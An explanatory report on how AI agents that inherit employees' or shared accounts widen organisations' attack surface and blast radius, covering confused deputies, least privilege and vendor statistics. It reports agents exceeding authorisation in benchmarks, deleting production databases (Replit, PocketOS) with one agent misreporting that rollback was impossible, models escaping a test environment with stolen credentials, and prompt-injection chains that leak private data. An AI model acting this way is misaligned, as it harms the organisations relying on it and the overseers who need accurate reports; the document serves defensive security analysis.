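# How AI agents with inherited permissions enlarge an organisation's attack surface

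## How AI agents get access to an organisation's systems

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. For example, an agent connected to the necessary systems can open an invoice, compare it with the order and pay it. Organisations often connect an agent by reusing an existing account, such as an employee's login or an account set up for other software. The agent then has inherited permissions, meaning it can do whatever that account can do, whether or not the task requires it.

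AI agents are already common in company systems. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Of the respondents, 67% said their organisation used agents to automate tasks, and 56% said it had agents working with internal applications. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the figures are best treated as rough estimates.

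### One request, step by step

Suppose an account manager, Maria, uses an agent that her company has connected to its file store and customer database. She types "update the customer record from this report" and names a file.

1. The agent software, meaning the ordinary program that surrounds the model, already has Maria's login. It sends the model her sentence, along with a list of the available tools and the arguments each one takes.
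2. The model writes a tool call, a request that names a tool and its argument values. Here it names a file-reading tool and the report. This is only text, and nothing has opened the file yet.
3. The agent software executes the call. It attaches a credential (a password, key, token or logged-in session that proves to a system who is acting) and contacts the file store, which checks the credential and returns the report.
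4. The software adds the report's text to the model's input. The model writes a second tool call: update customer record 4417, field "billing address", with the new address as the value.
5. The software attaches a credential for the customer database. The database checks it, looks up what the account behind it may do, and writes the new address.
6. The database returns a confirmation, and the model tells Maria that the job is done.

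*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, describes the same loop and explains that it may run many times before the user sees an answer. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. MCP relies on OAuth, an older standard through which a user or administrator consents to one application acting in another. That consent is called an OAuth grant, and the application carries it to the target system as a token.

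Each component in the chain has different information about who is acting. The agent software has Maria's login and the model's output. The model has text that contains both her sentence and the report. The database receives a credential and a well-formed request, which don't identify Maria, the model or the report's author unless the credential includes their names. The database therefore identifies who changed record 4417 solely by the credential the software attached in step 5.

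### Whose account the agent uses

AI agents usually get access to an organisation's systems in three ways. The last column of the table gives the share of Baron's respondents who reported each. The shares overlap because many organisations use more than one.

| Arrangement | Permissions in force | Typical log entry in the customer database | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's own session or OAuth grant | Maria's, sometimes narrowed by the grant | Maria updated record 4417 | 31% |
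| A shared service account | The account's, whoever is asking | crm-integration updated record 4417 | 43% |
| An identity of the agent's own | Those assigned to the agent | records-agent updated record 4417 | 36% |

Letting an agent use an employee's access is the quickest option to set up. According to NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026), a post drawing on public comments about the concept paper, people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials, or run an agent on their own computer under their own user account. With an OAuth grant, Maria doesn't share her password, can withdraw the grant later, and can give the agent less than her full access. In practice, the grant often covers almost all of it. Auth0, an identity vendor, says few products let a user set the limit she has in mind, such as allowing contact details for the accounts she is working on now but nothing from the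 legal holding queue.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, says that systems often log an agent's action exactly as if the user had taken it herself. If an agent enters a wrong address, for example, the log attributes the change to the user, who may never have seen it. The paper recommends a credential that names both the user and the agent, so that the log can name both too.

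A service account is an account for software, often shared and long-lived. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore as the system's "unit of accountability". They used the term protection group for a principal that several people may use. A service account shared by two agents and a nightly script works like a protection group whose members include software. A log entry correctly names the account but doesn't show which of the three acted. Auth0 calls such an entry "almost no information at all". To find out, an investigator would have to match timestamps against the agent software's own records, if anyone kept them.

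Sharing also lets people do things through the agent that their own permissions don't allow. A colleague of Maria's who is only allowed to read customer records can ask the agent to edit one, and the database will accept the edit because the service account has permission. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (2026) gives two examples of permissions this broad: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

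Giving an agent its own identity improves the record of what it did. In Salesforce, a widely used customer database, the security company Cyata found that a support case opened by an agent listed "EinsteinAgent Customer Support" as its creator. Agents can be harder to identify in the logs of Microsoft's Entra, the directory in which many companies keep their accounts. Microsoft documents a log field, agentType, that marks an identity as an agent's, but it warns in a separate FAQ that the audit logs do not distinguish agents by default. Operations by an agent identity are logged as those of a service principal, Microsoft's term for a software account, and operations by an agent that has its own user account are logged as a user's. An administrator may have to look up the identifier to learn which entries came from agents.

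A log entry that names only the agent doesn't show who asked for the change. A draft submitted to the IETF (2026), the body that develops internet standards, therefore proposes sending the user's details with the request, so that they can inform the access decision and appear in the audit trail.

Real deployments mix these arrangements. Red Canary, a security firm, lists three ways an agent can work in Entra: on behalf of a human user, autonomously, or through its own user account. Giving an agent its own identity doesn't necessarily narrow its access. Cyata notes that a Salesforce agent with its own identity can still run custom code containing somebody else's credentials. Of Baron's respondents, 36% reported dedicated agent identities, but only 18% said that the agent's own permissions typically determine its access, while 23% named the permissions of the person making the request.

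The most common answer in the survey, at 52%, was an application or workload identity, which is an account belonging to a piece of running software. It doesn't fit neatly into any of the three rows, because the account could be for one agent or for a platform that hosts fifty, and the survey doesn't separate the two. The survey's headline that most agents "borrow" an identity depends on how one counts this group.

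The survey also found that 32% of organisations can distinguish human from agent activity "very clearly". The executive summary describes the other 68% as unable to distinguish them clearly, but that group includes everyone who gave a middling answer. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator, though most of those agreed only somewhat. These results suggest that attribution is patchy rather than absent.

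### Least privilege and ambient authority

The usual standard for how much access an agent should have comes from the same 1975 paper. Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder wanted this mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error, and added that it leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. They offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to examine a design more closely.

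To carry out Maria's request, the agent needs permission to read one file and change one field in one record, for perhaps a minute. Her account can open thousands of records, all day. It is hard to limit the agent's permissions in advance to what it will need, because Maria may mention any record. The developer of a payroll program, by contrast, knows which files it will open. Booth and colleagues asked the public, as an open question, how an organisation can establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. The easy answer is to give the agent enough access for every request that might come up.

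The surplus can do harm because of ambient authority. A program has ambient authority when it only has to name an object and an operation, and the system supplies the permission from the program's account or identity. Ordinary desktop computers work this way, which is why a word processor that Maria starts can generally open any file she can. The agent in the walk-through also has ambient authority. Its tool call contained the number 4417, but nothing about permission and nothing to show that Maria meant only that customer. The software would have attached the same credential to a call for record 4418.

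### Attack surface and blast radius

Attack surface and blast radius are different, but people who write about agents often confuse them. The attack surface is all the points and paths through which an attacker can affect a system or take data from it. The blast radius is everything that an attacker, or a mistaken agent, can read, change or destroy from one compromised component. An agent that reads mail from anyone on the internet but can only sort it into folders has a large attack surface and a small blast radius. An agent that takes typed commands from a single administrator and has full rights over the customer database has a small attack surface and a large blast radius.

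Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treats attack surface and blast radius separately. They say that every component of an agent system, including tools, memory and outside data sources, widens the attack surface. To limit the blast radius, or how far a failure can spread, they recommend isolating agents and segmenting the environments in which the agents run.

Inherited permissions most directly affect blast radius. If Maria's company moves the agent from her account to a narrower one, the agent can reach fewer records, but the report is just as open to tampering. Inherited permissions also enlarge the attack surface. Before the agent arrived, an outsider who wanted to change a customer record needed a login or a flaw in the database. Now the outsider could also do it through the text of a report, using prompt injection, which means placing text where a model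 will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the classic account of a program misusing its authority on someone else's behalf. The story involves no AI. Hardy calls it nearly true and sets it about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

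Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The staff had altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX called STAT. Users weren't supposed to write to that directory, so the staff gave the compiler itself a special permission, the "home files license", to write there. SYSX also held BILL, the file containing the company's billing information. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing data.

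No check had failed, since the operating system had correctly identified the compiler and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. But the compiler's identity was not enough to decide whether it should write to a given file, because it had authority from two sources. Its licence was meant for the statistics, and the authority of the user who ran it should have governed the debugging output. When the compiler asked to open a file, it could not indicate which authority it was using. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use it on behalf of someone who lacks it.

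Hardy goes through the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write output files to other directories, but users had good reasons to put output there. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but the directory did not exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse BILL by name, but then somebody would have to edit the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. That would have prevented this accident, but some applications soon needed more than two.

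Hardy preferred to solve the problem with capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket proving that whoever presents it may access the object it names. The compiler would hold one ticket for STAT, and the user would pass it another for the output file instead of a file name. A user without a ticket for BILL could not make the compiler write to it, because the compiler's own ticket would work only for STAT. The same ticket would both identify the output file and grant permission to write to it. Hardy had an interest in this conclusion, since he was senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system was built on capabilities, but his diagnosis does not depend on that product.

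The Australian Signals Directorate guidance includes a hypothetical case very close to his. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, and nothing checks whether the insider's do. An agent running on the requester's own login would not help this insider, since it could delete only what the insider could already delete. But it would still be a deputy for outsiders, such as whoever wrote Maria's report, because the agent reading the report can access the customer database and they cannot.

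In Maria's case, a capability would be a ticket to change the billing address in record 4417. If a line in the report led the agent to try to change record 4418, the database would refuse the call. But it would accept a false address from the report for the right customer, because the ticket permits that change.

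## Why borrowed permissions reach further in an agent's hands

An agent that runs on Maria's login has the same permissions as Maria, but her company can still lose more through the agent than through her. The agent may use access that she has but never uses. It can also connect systems that she would keep apart, so that permissions that are harmless separately can be combined to steal data. If several people share one agent, they may use it to get things they can't open themselves.

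A fix for one of these problems may do nothing for the others. For example, if the company gives every employee a separate agent on that employee's login, nobody can borrow a colleague's access any more, but each agent still has all of its owner's unused permissions.

### Access that people rarely use

Most permissions in large organisations go unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis of cloud accounts in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study that found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that build and test software automatically) had more access than they needed.

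Companies can usually give human employees more access than their jobs require without serious consequences. A salesperson who could export the whole customer database usually has no reason to, may not know how, and would expect awkward questions afterwards. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, distinguishes the actions a system permits from the smaller set that somebody has assigned. Software enforces the limits of the larger set, but only process, review and convention keep people within the smaller one. For example, an engineer who restarts another team's service without being asked has caused an incident, even though the system permitted it.

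Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, the code-hosting service, with a classic personal access token covering the user's repositories. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository. A token narrow enough for that task would not let the assistant fix a failing build next.

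Several groups have tested whether agents use permissions they don't need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 tasks, each with six tools. Any of the six could do the job, but three had broader privileges than the others. Six of the models, in more than 30% of tasks, used a broader tool before trying all the narrower ones. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

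The experimenters also made the narrow tools fail for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a dropped connection. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in 5 cases, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Such errors are routine in company systems, and an agent that has a broader tool may respond by using it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, asked more generally whether agents keep to what the user asked for. They started from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping, built 286 tasks, and ran them with four models in three kinds of agent software. Agents exceeded the user's authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In one run, the user asked for this quarter's target figure, which the agent was supposed to find in its workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash listed the running processes, searched the home directory outside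 the workspace and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps. Raising the models' reasoning effort made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high).

Zhang and colleagues built their tasks around pressures that had caused trouble before and deliberately left the unauthorised action possible, so the 19.2% doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work. *SNARE* (2026) reports a similar 19.51% for coding agents, but its scenarios were also designed to provoke overstepping, so the agreement may well be a coincidence. In one *SNARE* scenario, the prompt was only for a database migration, but all four agents opened a file of production credentials.

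The wording of a request also affects whether an agent oversteps. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found that the coding agent Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was authorised to do, but overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios when that statement was removed. Maria's request, "update the customer record from this report", contains no such statement.

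Kanchi's experiments are the best evidence against assuming that an agent will try everything it can. Two agents running the same model each had to finish a software release, and each had permission to cancel the other's jobs. When the prompt did not list cancelling as a possible action, none of the three models tested did it in 624 runs, although the tool was available throughout. Some of GLM-5's runs contained empty replies, so its results are slightly weaker evidence. Kanchi then listed the action, rewarded each agent for beating the other and spelled out the payoff. GLM-5 interfered in 18 of 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 52.

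Together these results suggest that unused access becomes dangerous when something draws the agent's attention to it, such as an error message, an option in a list or a password in a file it opens for another reason. This doesn't mean that agents test every permission they have, but companies can't easily predict which of these cues an agent will come across.

### Permissions that are harmless apart

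An agent that can both read Maria's mail and post to the web could publish her inbox, and her account would permit every step. Neither permission would be enough alone. Maria has both permissions too, but she is unlikely to comply if a stranger emails her an instruction to publish her inbox, while an agent that reads the same email may do it.

Security practitioners use the name "lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Parkinson and colleagues stress that the danger comes from the combination and can't be found in any single call. They cite a reported attack on the GitHub arrangement described above, in which an instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A check on the user's permissions would have allowed both actions, because the user was permitted to do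 each.

Companies also rely on the separation between applications more than they may realise. Okta, an identity vendor, gives the example of a company with sales data in Salesforce and payroll in Workday, where a stolen sales credential can't be used to read payroll. An agent connected to both removes that barrier. An agent can also cross the boundary between projects within a single account. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a study of scientific computing centres, considers a researcher who belongs to two projects. An agent working on one can read the other's data and disclose it through an approved channel. Account-level permission checks won't flag the read, because the researcher is a legitimate member of both projects.

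Revoking a permission doesn't necessarily stop an agent from combining it with one granted later. Once the model has read a payroll file, the text stays in its input, and the agent can leak it if it later gets permission to send mail. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose counting every permission an agent has held since its session began, including those it no longer has.

### Counting the paths

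The possible paths from input to action multiply as an agent gains inputs and tools. Suppose an agent reads three inputs that outsiders can write to (incoming mail, web pages and support tickets) and has five tools, which send mail, edit customer records, write files, issue refunds and change calendar entries. Text from any input might influence any tool, so there are up to 3 × 5 = 15 paths.

The company now adds a chat connector, which lets the agent read messages from outside guests and post its own. This brings the total to four inputs and six tools, or 4 × 6 = 24 paths. Nine of these are new: five from chat messages to the old tools, three from the old inputs to the chat tool, and one from chat messages to the chat tool. In general, m inputs and n tools give m × n paths, and a connector that adds one input and one tool creates m + n + 1 more. Each such connector therefore adds more paths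 than the one before.

The result is an upper bound because a path is usable only if the outsider's text reaches the model in a session where the tool is available, the model acts on that text, and no other control stops the call. Many paths are also useless to an attacker. The route from mail to refunds counts the same as the route from mail to calendar entries, so the count is a poor guide to likely losses.

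The upper bound applies only to pairs of one input and one tool. Stealing data usually takes a chain of three tools, in which one brings in the attacker's text, another reads private data and a third sends that data out. An agent can have more of these chains than input-tool pairs.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, looked for such chains among 1,360 MCP servers, programs that offer agents tools through the Model Context Protocol. They found 128 servers that could bring in outside content, 155 that could read private data and 96 that could send data over a network. Only two could do all three. But people install servers together, and there are about 1.9 million ways to choose one for each role (128 × 155 × 96).

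Nobody installs all of them, and many of the combinations wouldn't work. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains, nine of them by randomly pairing tools from different servers, and tried each ten times with the software set to run without human approval. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a tool for reading work plans and a tool for creating folders in a music collection, and the researchers found it hard to get a model to use these together naturally. In a further test with seven models, two never completed the attack. The number of counted paths an attacker can use therefore depends partly on the model, which a company may change without changing any permissions.

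### Shared agents and the confused deputy

Maria's colleague could edit records through a shared service account, and people can also use such an account to read things they shouldn't. In a scenario that the security vendor Wing Security contributed to The Hacker News, a new hire with limited permissions asks the marketing team's agent why customers leave and gets back sensitive details about particular customers.

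Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the condition exactly. Their framework has a set R of permitted pairs, where the pair (a, b) means that a may access or influence b. A confused deputy attack occurs when a logged-in user makes a request, the agent's action accesses a target, and both of these hold:

- (user, target) ∉ R, so the user lacks permission for the target.
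- (agent, target) ∈ R, so the agent has it.

In one example, an employee asks an agent to "show me all employee salaries". She doesn't have permission to access the HR database, but the agent does, for administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, she gets the salaries. Hardy's compiler fits the same pattern because it was allowed to write to a directory closed to users.

If the database receives only the agent's credential, something else in the chain has to identify who made the request and look up that person's permissions. Checking that the person is a genuine employee isn't enough. Siu and colleagues class the attack as a failure of source authorisation, but their formal test for that property checks only whether the source of the instruction is authenticated, which it is in this case. Comparing the two pairs does expose the problem.

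How well the comparison works depends on how finely R divides the target. Many useful agents fetch information for people from systems those people can't open themselves. For example, an HR agent that tells an employee how much leave she has left may read a database she can't access. This meets the condition for an attack if the target is the whole database, but not if it is her own leave record, which she is entitled to see.

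A shared agent can also mix up information it has already been given. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says this happens partly because developers train most models to talk with one user at a time. It cites leakage rates of roughly 40% when models summarised meetings between several parties, even when the prompt included explicit privacy instructions. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) found that privacy violations increased as interactions went on, though it tested synthetic scenarios with simulated people. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) concludes that a service holding several customers' data can't rely on the model's choices for security, because the same input may produce a different choice next time.

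The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories so that it can approve purchases and write to suppliers without delays. The organisation reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's permissions, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because they show a trusted agent doing what its account allows.

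The agencies call this a confused deputy too, although it doesn't quite meet the condition in Siu and colleagues' framework, because the attacker comes in through a tool and never logs in as a user. Companies commonly have one person agree a contract and another approve the payment, so that a fraud needs both. The procurement agent can undo this precaution because it can do both jobs from one account.

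### Damage without an attacker

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to production systems. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it anyway.

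Most of the details come from Lemkin's social media posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database. The agent's explanation that it had panicked deserves less weight, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question and had just been wrong about the rollback.

Whatever the freeze consisted of, it left the agent able to write to the production database. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode for the agent. With the databases separate, an agent working in development can misread or ignore an instruction without reaching the live data.

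A similar accident hit PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in April 2026. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, its founder said that a coding agent doing routine work in a test environment ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held the production database. Writing for the hosting company, Railway, Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent had found a Railway token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account. A person deleting the volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since added the same delay to that interface.

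Nobody had attacked either company. The vendor Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 such cases. In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues compared 87 matched pairs of tasks, in which one version contained a malicious instruction and the other an ordinary workplace pressure. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with the malicious instruction and 23.5% with the ordinary pressure. Developers' training of models to resist obvious attacks may explain the difference, although the experiment didn't test this. A company that screens only for hostile text will miss the cases where agents overstep under ordinary pressure.

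### Is any of this new?

Some security professionals think agents have mostly exposed existing problems. TechRadar's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, an opinion piece by the chief marketing officer of the email security company Mimecast, puts this bluntly. It describes an agent running on an employee's access as insider risk "with the latency taken out". On this view, companies should extend their existing access reviews, monitoring and procedures for departing staff, though the article accepts that some existing tools won't be adequate. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance likewise tells organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks, but warns that autonomy can amplify conventional risks.

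Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* applies this argument to PocketOS, where a token created to manage website domains could also delete a production database. The article says Railway gave every token full permissions. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. On either account, the company would have been exposed even without an agent, because any employee or contractor in a hurry could have used the token to delete the database.

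In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, security chief at the data-access company Immuta, argues that an agent should have less trust than the person using it, even when that person is entitled to the data, because it may find ways to do a task that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions. He also thinks that excess access builds up differently for agents: an employee typically accumulates it over years of changing jobs, whereas an agent may serve several people with different permissions from the start and may create another agent to do part of the work.

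Both men work for companies that sell products to address the problem they diagnose, and they are partly answering different questions. The older explanation accounts well for what went wrong at Replit and PocketOS. In each case, a tighter limit on access would have prevented the loss, and security teams have known to set such limits since Saltzer and Schroeder.

But the older explanation gives less help with deciding how much access to grant. A company sets an employee's permissions assuming that she will leave most of them unused, know production from testing, and stop to ask when something looks odd. Abdelwahab says of PocketOS that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. That is one company's impression, and Railway had reasons to put some of the blame on the agent. The tests of over-privileged tool use are consistent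 with that impression, though, and they support Scott's view that access that is reasonable for Maria may be too much for her agent.

Applying least privilege to agents is also harder than it sounds. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), it has to cover which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool it picks, and which arguments it supplies. It also has to limit the data returned to the model and the access given to any sub-agent. An ordinary access review, which checks whether an employee still needs her account, covers few of these points.

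The TechRadar article includes a case in which the agents' access is hard to describe as inherited. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal security test searched for the answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. They used a previously unknown software flaw and stolen credentials to get out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems. The article calls this novel, but argues that most organisations are more likely to see an agent use an opening that somebody left by mistake. That seems right for now, at least for companies that aren't testing their agents' ability to hack.

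How much less trust an agent should get also depends on the model. In Kanchi's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered with the other agent in 100 runs, including under conditions where older models did so nine times out of ten. Opus 5.5 showed signs of recognising that it was in a test, so its result is harder to interpret. About 88% of the two models' explanations described interfering as harmful or unfair, while about 28% said that the other agent's work wasn't theirs to touch. A model that refuses because an action seems harmful or unfair may still take unauthorised actions that look harmless, such as deleting the promotional emails from an inbox it was only asked to review.

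## What the published estimates of attack-surface growth measure

Security vendors publish many statistics about AI agents, most of which count something relatively easy, such as accounts, unused permissions or people who say they have had an incident. People often quote these statistics as evidence of how fast the attack surface is growing, but hardly any of them measure that growth.

### Growth stated as a percentage

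NetFoundry's *Every CISO feels the pressure to secure AI. Almost none feel ready* (2026) reports a survey of 200 security and technology executives at US companies with at least 1,000 employees. On average, they expected their external attack surface to grow by 14% over the next 12 months. The research firm Global Surveyz conducted the survey online in May and June 2026.

The 14% is a forecast, and NetFoundry's summary gives no unit for it. One executive may have been thinking of internet-facing servers and another of a general increase in security concerns. NetFoundry's *Your AI Platform Roadmap is Also Your Attack Surface Roadmap* calls the projection a floor because it covers only AI deployments already under way or planned. That is true only if the executives judged those deployments correctly. NetFoundry's press release, *Survey Report* (2026), leads with the finding that all 200 executives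 said AI was expanding their attack surface, but this does not measure the size of the expansion.

"External" usually refers to what an outsider can reach over the internet. Maria's agent might add nothing to that, even though a stranger's text can cause it to edit the customer database. NetFoundry sells software that connects AI systems without leaving network ports open to the internet, so its survey covered the kind of exposure its product reduces.

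Two other percentages are easy to mistake for attack-surface growth. TrendAI's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 2,130 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in AI software in 2025, up 34.6% in a year, compared with a 17.9% rise for all software. The total rises when researchers look harder, and an agent can have far too much access without containing any such flaw. PocketOS, for example, lost its database through a valid token. IBM (2026) reported a 56% increase in AI-enabled breaches, meaning attacks in which criminals used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware.

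### Accounts per employee

Vendors also often quote the ratio of machine identities to human ones. A machine identity is an account or credential that software uses, such as a service account, a certificate or a key. CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025) put the ratio at 82 to 1, and Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) put it at 109 to 1. The page for Aembit's *The Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) displays 50 to 1.

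The two higher figures, 82 machine identities in the 2025 edition and 109 in the 2026 one, may not show a trend, despite the 33% rise. The same research firm, Vanson Bourne, ran both surveys, with 2,600 cybersecurity decision-makers for the first and 2,930 for the second. But Palo Alto Networks says that 79 of the 109 are AI agents, which leaves 30 of every other kind. Either most of the 82 were already agents, or companies closed more than half of their other machine accounts within a year, or respondents classified them differently. The last explanation seems the most plausible.

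At 79 agents per person, a company with 1,000 employees would have 79,000 agents. About 86% of the respondents were executives or senior managers, who may not have had an inventory to consult. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, reports that a third of IT and security staff had no idea how many agents or other non-human identities their company used.

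Palo Alto Networks' respondents expected the number of AI agents to grow by 85% and human identities by 56% in the next 12 months. If both forecasts came true, the number of agents per person would rise by 19%, from 79 to about 94 (79 × 1.85 ÷ 1.56). Few employers expect their workforce to grow by more than half in a year, so either the respondents counted several accounts per employee or the forecasts are rough.

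Even an exact ratio would be a poor measure of attack surface. If a company replaces one shared service account with three narrow ones, the ratio goes up while each agent's access shrinks. If it gives an agent an employee's login, the ratio doesn't change, because the agent has no identity of its own. Palo Alto Networks sells identity software, and so did CyberArk, so a count of identities suits their business.

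### The 96% of permissions that go unused

The best data on excess access come from logs. Oso, which sells authorisation software, and Cyera, which sells data security software, studied 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days. Oso's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that workers used 4% of their permissions.

Cyera's own *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (19 March 2026) gives 4% as a share of workers, whereas Oso's headline 4% is a share of permissions. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers took any action during the 90 days, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. Oso's page also includes both of these figures.

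The difference matters to anyone estimating how much an agent adds. Suppose Maria has 100 permissions in the customer database:

- If she uses 4 of them, an agent on her login can do 25 times as many kinds of thing as she does (1 ÷ 0.04).
- If she uses 17, the agent can do about 6 times as many (1 ÷ 0.17).

Maria works in the database every day, so 6 is the better estimate for her. The estimate of 25 averages her with colleagues who never open it. An agent using one of those colleagues' logins would gain 100 permissions that the colleague never used, but people have little reason to connect an agent to an application they don't use. Unused applications matter more when a company gives an agent a single login that opens all of them.

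The two 4% figures don't follow from each other. If 4% of workers were active in each application, everyone had the same number of permissions, and active workers used 17% of theirs, the share of all permissions in use would be 0.04 × 0.17, or 0.7%. Both figures can still be right if active workers have more permissions than other people, or if a few applications are much busier than most. For 4% of all permissions to be in use at the same 17% rate, active workers would need to hold about 24% of all permissions (0.04 ÷ 0.17).

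Both multiples also count types of action, not records. Oso's *The World Is Overpermissioned. That’s a Problem for AI Agents* (2026), an earlier version of the study, gives the example of an employee who can read 500 sales opportunities and opens one, which counts as using 100% of that permission. Her agent could read the other 499 without raising the count.

Oso reports separately on records and says workers touched 9% of the sensitive data they could reach, which suggests that an agent could reach about 11 times as much as its owner touches. That multiple may be far too low for a single employee, because Oso's worked example pools a whole team. In the example, 200 customer success staff can each open 50,000 records, and the 150 who log in open 4,000 different records between them, or 8%. If no two of them opened the same record, each opened about 27 on average, and an agent on one of those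 logins could reach nearly 1,900 times as many records as its owner had opened.

Some of the unused access is there for good reason. A ninety-day period can miss an annual task, or a week when an employee covers for a colleague. The averages also hide large differences between companies. Cyera found that most organisations gave about 5% of their Salesforce users administrative access, but a few gave it to nearly 30%.

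The sample isn't representative either. Oso describes it as companies that already take security seriously enough to buy access-management tools. Cyera says that 13% of the workforce can reach regulated data and 31% can modify or delete it, which can't be right as written. In Oso's version, the 31% refers to sensitive data, which appears to be a broader category.

Neither company's figures include observations of agents using these permissions. Oso compares a human team that opens 9% of its records in 90 days with an agent that could open all of them in seconds, and labels the comparison illustrative. It also says that agents run continuously and test what they can do. Kanchi's agents didn't behave like that unless the prompt pointed out the harmful option. The Oso and Cyera data are good evidence that inherited permissions enlarge the blast radius, but estimating the likely damage would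 also require data on how agents behave.

### Teleport's 4.5 times

The most quoted figure linking excess access to harm comes from *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) by Teleport, which sells identity and access software. The survey used telephone interviews in December 2025 with 205 infrastructure security leaders at organisations with 500 to more than 10,000 employees. Of the organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed, 76% had experienced or suspected an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to the access its task required. Teleport rounds the ratio of these percentages, 4.47, to 4.5.

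Teleport's 4.5x figure is a ratio between the shares of organisations that had an incident. An organisation with one incident counts the same as one with twenty, so the data do not support Teleport's claim of "4.5x fewer incidents". Across the whole sample, 35% reported a confirmed incident and another 24% only suspected one. Teleport also defines AI in infrastructure broadly enough to include chat tools and compliance automation, so some of the incidents may not have involved an agent.

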